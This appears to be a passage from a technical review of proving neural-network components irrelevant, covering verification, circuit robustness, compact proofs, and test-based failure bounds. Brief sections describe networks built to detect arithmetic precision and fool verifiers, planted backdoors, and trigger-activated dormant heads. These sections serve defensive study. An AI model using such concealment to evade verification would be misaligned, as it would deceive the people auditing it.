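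In one example of result-preserving redundancy, a small network has one input and assigns label 1 whenever that input is above 0.1. One neuron activates only when the input is above 0.2, where it raises label 1's score and lowers the other label's. For an input of 0.5, label 1 scores 1.3 and the other label scores 0.3. Without the neuron, the scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so label 1 still wins. Deleting the neuron never changes the decision, because it activates only for inputs where label 1 would win without it.

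Relaxed redundancy covers neurons that are almost stable. Suppose a verifier has shown that a neuron's sum lies between a lower bound $lb$, which is negative, and an upper bound $ub$, which is positive. The straight line with the smallest worst-case error is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{ub}{ub - lb}\,x + \frac{-lb \cdot ub}{2(ub - lb)}$$

and its largest error is

$$\frac{-lb \cdot ub}{2(ub - lb)}$$

If the sum is between −0.1 and 2, the error is $0.2 / 4.2$, or about 0.048. Replacing the neuron with zero would cause an error of up to 2, about 42 times as large. The neuron's *bend* is nearly irrelevant, but the neuron itself may matter a great deal, and zero ablation would probably show this.

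Replacing several neurons increases the error, but a replaced neuron can't amplify the error it receives, because the line's slope is below 1. Lahav and Katz prove that the error at the neuron's output is at most the incoming error plus the neuron's own. The weights between layers can still magnify the error. For example, a connection with a weight of 10 turns an error of 0.048 into 0.48.

Lahav and Katz tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft made up of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Over the whole input domain, 4.2% of the neurons were phase-redundant, and nearly all of these were always off. Allowing an error of 0.001 per neuron raised the total to 4.6% and guaranteed that the output would change by at most 2.64. Allowing 0.01 raised the total only to 4.9%, while the limit on the output change rose to 525.1. They say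 these limits are far from tight, so the actual changes may be much smaller, but a limit of 525.1 is probably too loose to justify removing anything.

### Slicing the input domain

A neuron that is needed somewhere in the domain may be redundant in most of it. Take a neuron with the sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, where both inputs are between 0 and 1. The sum can reach 0.5, so the neuron isn't always off. Halving each input's range divides the domain into four squares. The sum can be positive only in the square where both inputs are above 0.5. In the other three, the neuron is always off and can be removed.

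Lahav and Katz did this to an ACAS Xu network on a larger scale. Halving the range of each of the five inputs three times produced 32,768 slices, each with its own copy of the network to simplify. For each slice they combined cheap and expensive methods:

1. Mixed-integer programming, with about 10 seconds per query, found limits on each neuron's value. This alone showed that an average of 67.3% of the neurons were phase-redundant.
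2. On 50 randomly chosen slices, they then ran 100,000 random inputs per slice to rule out candidates that were clearly not redundant.
3. A verifier called Marabou checked the remaining candidates, with a limit of four hours per query.
4. They collected neurons that were individually result-preserving and asked the verifier whether removing a large group of them together preserved every answer. This worked in 75% of the slices.

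On average, 82.5% of the neurons in these 50 slices were removable. Another 7.2% remained undecided because the verifier timed out. In some slices every neuron was removable, which reduced the network to a linear function, while in another only 58% were.

Their introduction gives a reduction of up to 71% in overall network size. Fewer than 5% of the neurons could be removed over the whole domain, so a reduction on that scale depends on slicing. Most of the neurons removed this way are still needed in some slice, so slicing doesn't show that they are irrelevant to the system as a whole. The complete system consists of thousands of small networks plus a rule for choosing between them, which saves time on each input but takes more storage.

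Slicing also becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Halving the range of values for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce $2^{784}$ slices. Lahav and Katz suggest slicing a smaller layer in the middle of the network instead, but they didn't test this.

### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Hadad and colleagues apply verification directly to circuits and define two guarantees, which differ in what stays fixed and what varies. Let $f_G$ be the full model, and let $f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha)$ be the circuit's output on input $z$ when everything outside the circuit has the values $\alpha$.

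An *input-robust* circuit matches the model across a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of inputs, for one fixed choice of $\alpha$ such as zeros:

$$\|f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\|_p \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

The double bars denote the size of the difference. The region usually consists of a few real images and every image that differs from one of them by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel.

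A *patching-robust* circuit matches the model on a few fixed reference inputs $x_j$, while the replacement values vary:

$$\|f_C(x_j \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x_j)\|_p \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(\mathcal{Z}) \text{ and every } x_j$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$ contains all the values that the components outside the circuit take when the full model runs on inputs from $\mathcal{Z}$. This is resample ablation with infinitely many samples.

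Verifiers normally check a single network, but both guarantees compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and components outside the circuit are held at fixed values in the copy. The verifier then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than $\delta$. For patching robustness, the halves receive different inputs. The circuit runs on the reference image while the full model runs on any image in the region, and extra connections copy the full model's activations into the circuit's half to replace those of the components outside the circuit. A network with three branches can check both guarantees together.

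The search was ordinary greedy removal. One version tested each deletion on a batch of three images. The other deleted a component only when α,β-CROWN proved that the circuit would still match the model throughout the region, with a limit of 45 seconds per query. In the MNIST network the components were neurons, and in the other networks they were convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns.

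Hadad and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs (GTSRB), and TaxiNet, which steers a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway. The networks were small, with between 8 and 72 components. These are the results for input robustness, with zeros outside the circuit:

| Dataset | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Size of proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
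|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held because the search accepted only circuits that did. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a second on average, but most sampled circuits failed. Repairing them would have taken few extra components. On average, a proved circuit contained between 0.7 and 3.3 more components than a sampled one.

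Three unaltered images are a weak test, however. A search that also tried slightly altered versions of each image would probably have caught many of the failures. The experiment doesn't show how well such a search would do.

The result also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. In the table, circuits had to preserve the score of the correct class or, for TaxiNet, the predicted value. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the winning digit keep half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits held. But the proved circuits were then more than twice as large as the sampled ones (12.0 neurons versus 5.2).

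Fewer components can be proved removable when the region is wider. On MNIST, the proved circuits had 14.5 neurons when each pixel could change by up to 0.005, and 28.8, nearly the whole network, when each could change by up to 0.05. None of the sampled circuits held over the larger region. Some of the extra neurons in the proved circuits may actually be removable, because the search has to keep any component whose query runs out of time.

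### Patching over a continuous range

To test patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues built circuits with their own method, with zero patching and with mean patching, then checked whether each circuit held for every replacement value in the range.

| Dataset | Held: zero patching | Held: mean patching | Size: zero, mean, proved | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 90 minutes |
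| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 3 minutes |

These percentages leave out cases where the final check timed out. That makes little difference for most datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the check timed out in 31% of cases. The true figure for zero patching there could be from about 32% to 63%, depending on how those cases would have turned out.

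On MNIST, the proved circuits were smaller than those found by zero or mean patching, even though proof is a stricter standard. This is because the replacement values came from images almost identical to the reference image, with no pixel differing by more than 0.01. The components outside the circuit therefore kept nearly their normal values, a much milder change than setting them to zero.

If the region contained only the reference image, every component would receive its own value and the empty circuit would pass. Something similar happened once in a related experiment, where an empty circuit met both guarantees. Hadad and colleagues excluded it from the results.

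Patching robustness over a small region shows that the model tolerates small disturbances to the components outside a circuit on a few images, which doesn't justify deleting them. Input robustness with zeros is closer to what deletion requires, since it covers the values the components would have after deletion. Anyone relying on patching robustness should choose a region wide enough for the replaced activations to vary substantially.

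### What the proofs assume

These proofs cover very different domains. Serra and colleagues' MNIST results hold for every image whose pixels are between 0 and 1, including images that look like random noise. The circuits in Hadad and colleagues' experiments are guaranteed only for inputs very close to one of three images. Nobody knows how to write down the set of images that look like digits as constraints, and neither domain matches it exactly. Serra and colleagues came slightly closer by limiting the total brightness to the range observed in real digits, which also made the solver faster in about 70% of cases.

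Most of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers. Szász and colleagues give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in the single-precision format that many networks use. Suppose a neuron subtracts this sum from 0.5. In exact arithmetic its input is always −0.5, so a proof would show that it can be deleted, but on a single-precision machine its input is 0.5 and it is always active.

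A neuron like this is unlikely to arise by accident, but an attacker could build one. Szász and colleagues constructed networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their behavior in response. All the verifiers they tested failed to detect this behavior. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantees, and suggested using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

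For networks that nobody has tampered with, a wide margin gives some protection against rounding error. Rounding is much less likely to activate a neuron whose upper bound is −0.5 than one whose upper bound is −0.0000001. Proofs that depend on two large numbers cancelling exactly deserve more suspicion.

Analyzing the network's actual code would take rounding into account, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems each. Most verdicts were inconclusive and about 3% were wrong. Nearly all the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which in a test of irrelevance would mean keeping a component unnecessarily. But one tool declared ten unsafe programs safe, which is the error that soundness is supposed to rule out.

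The last assumption is that the verifier works correctly. Troxell and colleagues built problems whose answers they could derive by hand, and found faults in how popular verifiers handle numerical tolerances, as well as a programming error. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a benchmark in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. Any verifier that reports a proof there probably has a bug.

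Even deciding whether a counterexample is valid can be difficult. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits. In principle, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to stay within the limits, with no tolerance.

A verifier can also produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that the checker can be simple enough to verify formally, while fast verifiers are usually too complex for that. The verifier Marabou already produces such certificates. An engineer who relies on a proof to delete a component would then have to trust only the checker and the statement it checked, including the domain and kind of arithmetic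 the statement assumes.

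## How far proof reaches in language models

The largest networks that Serra and colleagues compressed exactly had 1,600 neurons. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 37,000 in its 12 layers, plus its attention heads. Its size alone would make it hard to verify, and transformers also multiply activations by one another in attention and divide by them in normalization, which plain ReLU networks don't do.

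### Products, quotients and depth

An attention head computes a query at the current token and a key at every token it can look back to. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of a value from each token. The scoring and the weighted sum both multiply one activation by another. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports that these products make a direct translation of a GPT-2-sized circuit into solver constraints intractable.

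A verifier can handle a ReLU exactly by splitting it at the bend into two linear cases. A product of two varying numbers curves everywhere, so no finite number of linear cases can represent it exactly. The verifier can still enclose the product between flat surfaces, but the gap between them grows with the range of each factor, and doubling both ranges quadruples it.

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds even for simple attention patterns. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose values are both 10, with weights anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The weights add up to 1, so the output is always 10. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and bounds the output between 4 and 16.

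Analyzing normalization loses information in a similar way. Suppose a residual stream has just two entries, $a$ and 0, where $a$ is between 2 and 4. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which leaves $a/2$ in the first entry, and then divides by the standard deviation, which is also $a/2$, so the first entry always becomes 1. An analysis that doesn't track that these two quantities are equal puts the result between 0.5 and 2. If $a$ could be close to zero, the analysis would give practically no upper limit.

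These errors carry over into the next layer. If each layer only doubled the width of the calculated ranges, they would be 4,096 times too wide after 12 layers. Ranges that wide would allow almost any next token, so the verifier couldn't rule out that any given component changes the prediction, and it would have to keep them all.

### Questions that are hard for any method

Tighter bounds would still not let us answer some questions. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard it is in principle to answer exact questions about circuits, and two of its results directly concern irrelevance.

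Deciding whether some circuit of at most $u$ neurons gives the same output as the whole network on a given input is NP-complete, which means that a proposed circuit is quick to check but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. If the circuit has to match the network on *every* input, the problem is in a harder class, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data fail elsewhere. Restricting the problem to shallow networks or accepting the standard kinds of approximate answer doesn't make it easy.

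The other result is about redundancy, meaning that every group of up to $k$ neurons from a given list can be removed without changing the output on a given input. A single group whose removal changes the output disproves this, but there is no known fast way to prove it. The proof is feasible only when the list is short. A list of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, while the 118 heads outside the Mary-and-John circuit have about $3 \times 10^{35}$. Proving redundancy for every input also requires the network to have few input units.

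Adolfi and colleagues proved these results for MLPs. Since transformers contain MLP blocks, the results bear on the search for neuron-level circuits in language models. The results concern the hardest network of a given size, so trained networks could be easier to analyze, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests they are not.

Soundly declaring a component irrelevant can avoid some of this difficulty, because it doesn't require finding the smallest circuit. If a verifier runs out of time, it can return "unknown" and the component stays in the circuit. The method's practical value depends on how many components the verifier can still rule out.

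### Compact proofs and pessimal ablation

*Pessimal* ablation takes the parts of a model that an explanation leaves out and sets them to the most damaging values they could take on any input. If the model still performs well, its actual performance must be at least that good. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers.

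Each proof by Gross and colleagues has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, run on the weights of any model of this type, never overstates the model's accuracy. The second is the record of running that calculation on a particular model. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

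Researchers trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer, one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs. The models paid much more attention to larger numbers, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much as the number just below it, and then copied whatever they attended to.

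The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the model works. The "cubic" proof, for example, considers only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the least favorable order. These are the average results for five of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
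|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic proof | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention scores and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter loses a further 25 points.

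Part of the loss comes from components that appear irrelevant under ablation. In these models, the order of the numbers has a small influence on attention. When Gross and colleagues set that influence to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so a researcher using ablation would ignore it. A proof that doesn't examine the influence in detail has to assume that it always works against the correct answer.

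The direct path, which runs from the last number to the output without passing through the attention head, is a more extreme case. It too contributes almost nothing to performance. Its effects on the scores are about 2.5, while copying favors the attended number by about 22. But when one proof strategy used only singular values, a rough measure of a matrix's overall strength, to bound the error from simplifying this path, the accuracy it could prove for this one-layer model fell to about 0.0003%, which is practically nothing.

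Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. Each unexplained remainder may be small in practice, but unless it is known how the remainders combine, the proof has to cover the worst case. Gross and colleagues also found signs that a more faithful understanding of the model gave tighter bounds for proofs of similar length.

These proofs establish something slightly different from irrelevance. They limit how often the model is wrong over the whole domain, but they don't identify the inputs on which an unexplained part matters. A proved accuracy of 95.31% shows that the unexplained parts can't lower accuracy over all the inputs by more than about 4.6 points.

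### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, doesn't expect such guarantees to scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including those incidental to the behavior. That usually means proving that something has no structure, which is hard even in pure mathematics. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time.

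ARC proposes *heuristic explanations* as an alternative. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, the best estimate is that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, subject to revision if someone discovers a pattern. ARC also released a heuristic explanation, drafted by Gabriel Wu, of the model from the compact-proofs paper. It follows roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy.

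ARC scores an explanation by adding the bits needed to state it to the bits of surprise that remain in the behavior. One of its examples is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, getting TRUE on all 256 possible inputs is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, which is 256 bits. One explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes 1 bit to state and lowers the total to about 107. Another is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, which leaves no surprise and gives a total of 23. Only this second explanation is a proof.

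A heuristic explanation could give a good estimate of how much removing a component is likely to matter, but it can't soundly show that the component is irrelevant. ARC gives the example of a neuron that detects curves in images and feeds into a later neuron. To guarantee how the later neuron responds, we would need to prove that no hidden "anti-curve" neuron cancels the signal, but a heuristic explanation assumes there is none. The backup heads and counterweights in GPT-2 are components of this sort, and researchers found them only by removing other components. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make its conclusions robust, and it expects to run that search during training, partly to catch deliberately planted backdoors.

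### Exact circuits that failed on fresh prompts

Somani still aimed for proof, but used a model built from parts that a solver can handle. The model had about 8,000 parameters, roughly as many as those in the compact-proofs experiments, and handled two tasks. One was to close a quotation with the same kind of quote mark, single or double, that had opened it. The other was to do the same with square and curly brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs. Somani directly verified circuits of three and six edges in the model.

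The next model was the size of GPT-2 small. It used LeakyReLU, which has a single bend, instead of GPT-2's curved activation function. It also used sparsemax, which turns attention scores into weights by a piecewise-linear rule. Together these changes raised the loss to 3.197, compared with 3.134 for a comparable GPT-2. Further training then removed all 25 normalization steps and raised the loss by only another 0.009. This eliminated division, but the products in attention remained.

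Before proving anything, Somani looked for small circuits that made the right choice on every prompt. A first attempt seemed to succeed, but its 128 prompts turned out to be 16 templates repeated eight times. Somani then ran three proper rounds, each time choosing circuits using one set of prompts and testing them once on fresh prompts, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. After each test, Somani added the fresh prompts to those used to choose circuits for the next round.

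| Round | Prompts used to choose | Correct on fresh prompts: brackets | Correct on fresh prompts: quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 247 of 256 | 256 of 256 |
| B | 512 | 255 of 256 | 256 of 256 |
| C | 768 | 512 of 512 | 511 of 512 |

In the first two rounds, the bracket circuits had made no mistakes on the prompts used to choose them. The circuit that finally passed had 340 edges and kept all 144 attention heads, so it didn't show that any head was irrelevant. Somani's repeated searches hadn't produced a smaller exact circuit, but that doesn't prove one is impossible. The quote circuit had 17 edges and missed a single prompt, even though the two tasks call for the same operation on different symbols. The number of components a model needs for a task evidently depends on how it happened to learn the task as well as how complicated the task is.

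The one error in a score of 255 out of 256 refutes the claim that the discarded components never change the choice, even though such a score would look excellent in most circuit papers.

### The route around two heads

For the quote task, Somani combined the third round's prompts into a fixed list of 1,280, half for each kind of quote mark. The selected circuit used two attention heads, head 11 in layer 7 and head 0 in layer 9. Removing both from the full model left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct. Anyone who allowed a 2% drop in accuracy would have declared both heads irrelevant.

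Removing the whole selected circuit left only 710 correct answers, and guessing would get about 640. Much of the model's performance therefore depended on the circuit as a whole, but the model had another way to produce correct answers without the circuit's two heads.

Somani replaced the attention calculation in each of the two heads with a short program that sets where the head attends, based on the tokens' identities and positions. The program's output is fixed for any one prompt, so the products of queries and keys disappear. Somani first planned to install these programs and retrain the entire model to restore its accuracy. Retraining eventually restored every choice, but the model no longer depended on the programs, and removing both changed nothing. In the 8,000-parameter model, a similar attempt to make the programs necessary had shifted the computation to a different head.

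Even before retraining, the model could do without the two heads on 1,256 prompts. Retraining only extended this to the remaining 24, although it had seemed to create a way around the programs.

The final version rules out any *new* route outside the program heads, because Somani trained only the parameters inside those heads and froze the rest. Removing the heads removes everything that training changed, so the rest of the model behaves exactly as it did before training and still gets 1,256 of 1,280 right. With its programs in place, the modified model gets all 1,280 right, but its general language ability is slightly worse than before (a perplexity of 25.6 instead of 24.7).

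### What the three-edge proof establishes

A last search on the 1,280 prompts found that head 0 in layer 9 wasn't needed. What remained was a circuit with three edges, from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, from there to the program in head 11 of layer 7, and from the program to the output. Somani proved four properties of it:

- It picks the right quote mark on all 1,280 prompts.
- Changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter, as defined in advance, don't change its choice.
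- Deleting any of the three edges makes it wrong on 640 of the prompts.
- Changing every number in the final residual stream by up to 0.01 never changes its choice.

Running the circuit on the list would be enough to check the first three, as Somani acknowledges for the choices themselves, though a proof in exact arithmetic also removes doubts about rounding. The fourth covers infinitely many cases. Let $m$ be the lead of the right quote mark over the wrong one, and let $u$ and $u'$ be the vectors that turn the final stream into their scores. Changing each entry by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the differences between the vectors. The choice is therefore safe if

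$$m > \epsilon \sum_i |u_i - u'_i|$$

The formula is this simple because the model has no final normalization. The least secure prompt tolerates changes of up to about 0.015. Checking all four properties on every prompt took 67 seconds, while an earlier encoding needed about 494 seconds just to set up one prompt.

As an irrelevance claim, the result is that in the modified model, on those 1,280 prompts, setting everything outside three edges to zero leaves the right quote mark ahead of the wrong one. It doesn't establish that either quote mark would be the model's top choice among all tokens. It also doesn't cover other prompts, and a solver found a short artificial input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The fourth property covers small disturbances at the end of the calculation, not new prompts. None of this shows that the original model contained such a circuit.

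The proof also doesn't show that the program head is necessary to the full model. The head is essential for half the prompts in the three-edge circuit, but removing the programs from the full model changes only 24 choices, because the old route is still there. The circuit works without that route and so correctly omits it, but an engineer who deleted the route from the full model as irrelevant would remove the model's backup.

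Formal checking can find errors that testing on a dataset misses. Somani wrote a small program to describe a different circuit, one that tracks quotes, and the program matched the circuit on every example in the dataset. A solver then searched every input in a bounded set and so found a three-token input (an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark) on which the program and the circuit disagreed.

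### Models with few connections

Another option is to train models whose circuits are easier to separate. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code, the sparsest with only about one nonzero weight in a thousand. At the same prediction error, the sparse models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

Their circuit for closing strings has nine edges. An early MLP block has one neuron that detects a quote mark and another that distinguishes single from double quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. Somani's verified circuit has the same general structure.

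The parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The 32 unused connections may be the most useful figure for irrelevance, because they are the only direct connections someone would have to examine to prove that nothing else affects those parts. Zero weights also make "no path" claims possible. If every route from a neuron to an output passes through a zero weight, the neuron can't affect that output on any input.

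Gao and colleagues did not prove their results but tested their circuits with mean ablation, which has the weaknesses described earlier. They also used another circuit to predict a failure outside the test prompts. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as the list gets longer. As predicted, the full model chose the wrong closing bracket on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

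Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations, so that the sparse model could stand in for the ordinary one. A proof about the sparse model would apply to the ordinary model only as far as the two match, so the mismatch would need to be bounded too.

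### Parts that can go in any combination

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and look for better parts to divide it into. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction in response. The method chooses subcomponents so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input.

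What sets this apart from most circuit methods is its standard for "not needed". A second network predicts a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent $c$ at each token, where 0 means removable and 1 means essential. The model should then give nearly the same output when its weight matrix is replaced by

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

for *every* choice of the multipliers $m_c$. Here $v_c$ is the direction that the subcomponent reads and $u_c$ the one it writes. (There is also a small leftover term, which must always be removable.) A subcomponent with $g_c = 0$ can therefore be fully present, absent or anywhere in between, whatever happens to the others. Two parts that cancel each other therefore both count as needed, as they do in Hadad and colleagues' strict test, which varies activations instead of weights.

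As we would expect from the result on redundancy, nobody can try every combination. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, an earlier method from the same line of work, tried random ones. The new method also uses gradients to search for the most damaging combination, and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Randomly removing parts of the rest raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Removing every subcomponent with a predicted importance of zero raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The discarded subcomponents therefore matter noticeably when removed together, even before any adversarial search.

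The search for damaging combinations did much more harm. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, by which point the output no longer resembled the original. Every removal involved only subcomponents that the method had predicted to be at least partly removable. These figures are lower limits on the possible damage, since a better search might find worse combinations, and Bushnaq and colleagues call theirs relatively primitive.

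Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable. The supposedly inactive parts are slightly involved in the output, but they matter only in very particular combinations on very particular inputs. Leaving them out makes the description far shorter and barely less accurate. This is a fair defense of the decomposition as an *explanation*, though they also think much greater robustness is achievable.

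It is less persuasive as a case for removal, because the predictions apply to one token at a time. A subcomponent that isn't needed here may be needed elsewhere, like the inactive heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues identified afresh on each run. Surviving every combination of deletions is, however, more than pruning strictly requires, since an engineer makes one particular set of deletions, which is unlikely to be the worst one.

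### Complete explanation as a research goal

If researchers understood every mechanism in a model, they could identify what is irrelevant to a behavior. Large laboratories now put less effort into that goal. Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued it, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proven difficult and that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for monitoring their internal activity more urgent. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

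In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (November 2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues wrote that they knew of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so they tested their circuit-finding method on models built to contain a known circuit.

Not everyone accepts the change of direction. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, from the weight-sparse transformer project, argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing because it makes it much easier to work out what a model is doing. The compact proofs lend this some support. In those one-layer models, the proofs had to assume the worst value for every unexplained part, and they lost accuracy as a result.

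## Which claims hold on inputs that were not tested

Researchers can't yet prove much about language models, so most claims that a component is irrelevant rest on a finite number of test prompts. An engineer who acts on such a claim is relying on it to hold for untested prompts too. The risk depends on how the new prompts differ from the tested ones and on the kind of claim.

### New inputs from the same distribution

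Suppose a researcher removes a component, draws $n$ prompts at random, and finds that the output stays within tolerance on all of them. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, meaning the share of all such prompts on which the removal changes the output by more than $\delta$. The chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

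The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 1,000 clean prompts, the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which allows up to 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million would take 30 million clean prompts.

The rule assumes that the prompts are independent. Somani's first set of 128 prompts was 16 templates repeated eight times, so a perfect score on it would give a bound of about 17%, not 2.3%. The rule also doesn't count prompts that the researcher used to choose which components to discard, since the researcher picked those components partly because they passed on those prompts.

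Testing many components separately also weakens the result. If a researcher tests the 118 heads outside the Mary-and-John circuit one at a time, each with its own 95% bound, up to six of those bounds could be wrong on average. For all 118 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each has to loosen from $3/n$ to about $7.8/n$. Removing all 118 heads together is a single test, so its bound is still $3/n$.

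### When the distribution shifts

Now suppose the model meets a different mix of prompts in use. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in testing and $Q(x)$ its probability in use. If no prompt becomes more than $w$ times as likely, then $Q(x) \le w\,P(x)$ for every $x$. Adding this up over the prompts on which the removal fails gives

$$\text{failure rate in use} \;\le\; w \times \text{failure rate in testing} \;\le\; \frac{3w}{n}$$

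If $w$ is 50, the 1,000 clean prompts guarantee only that the failure rate is below 15%. Restoring the 0.3% bound would take 50,000 clean prompts.

Suppose 1% of test prompts contain code, and removing a certain attention head causes a failure on a tenth of those. The failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, so a run of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of showing no failures. If half the prompts in deployment contain code, the failure rate rises to 5%.

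In practice $w$ is hard to know, and for text it can be enormous. If each token in a 100-token prompt becomes 1.1 times as likely, the whole prompt becomes nearly 14,000 times as likely. With 1,000 test prompts, the bound passes 100% once $w$ exceeds about 333. A researcher can estimate how the share of code or German prompts will change, but has to assume that the distribution of prompts within each category stays the same.

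No bound applies to prompts that had no chance of appearing in the test, because no finite $w$ covers them. If the test set contained no code, even a million clean results would give no bound for code. There is also no bound for prompts from an attacker, who can keep sending the one prompt that causes a failure.

### Heads that are dormant on some text

Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B is a real counterpart to the head that matters only on code. It is dormant on Wikipedia and active on GitHub. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* explains how a head can go dormant. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. A dormant head puts nearly all its attention on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. When the head encounters a token it responds to, its attention moves to informative tokens and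 its output grows.

The effect is clearest in a one-layer transformer. After certain trigger tokens, the model had to repeat the token before the trigger. After all other tokens, it could predict the next token from the current one alone. Zeroing the attention layer didn't affect predictions after ordinary tokens, but it made predictions after trigger tokens worse than random guessing. Testing only on inputs without triggers would have made the entire attention layer seem safe to remove.

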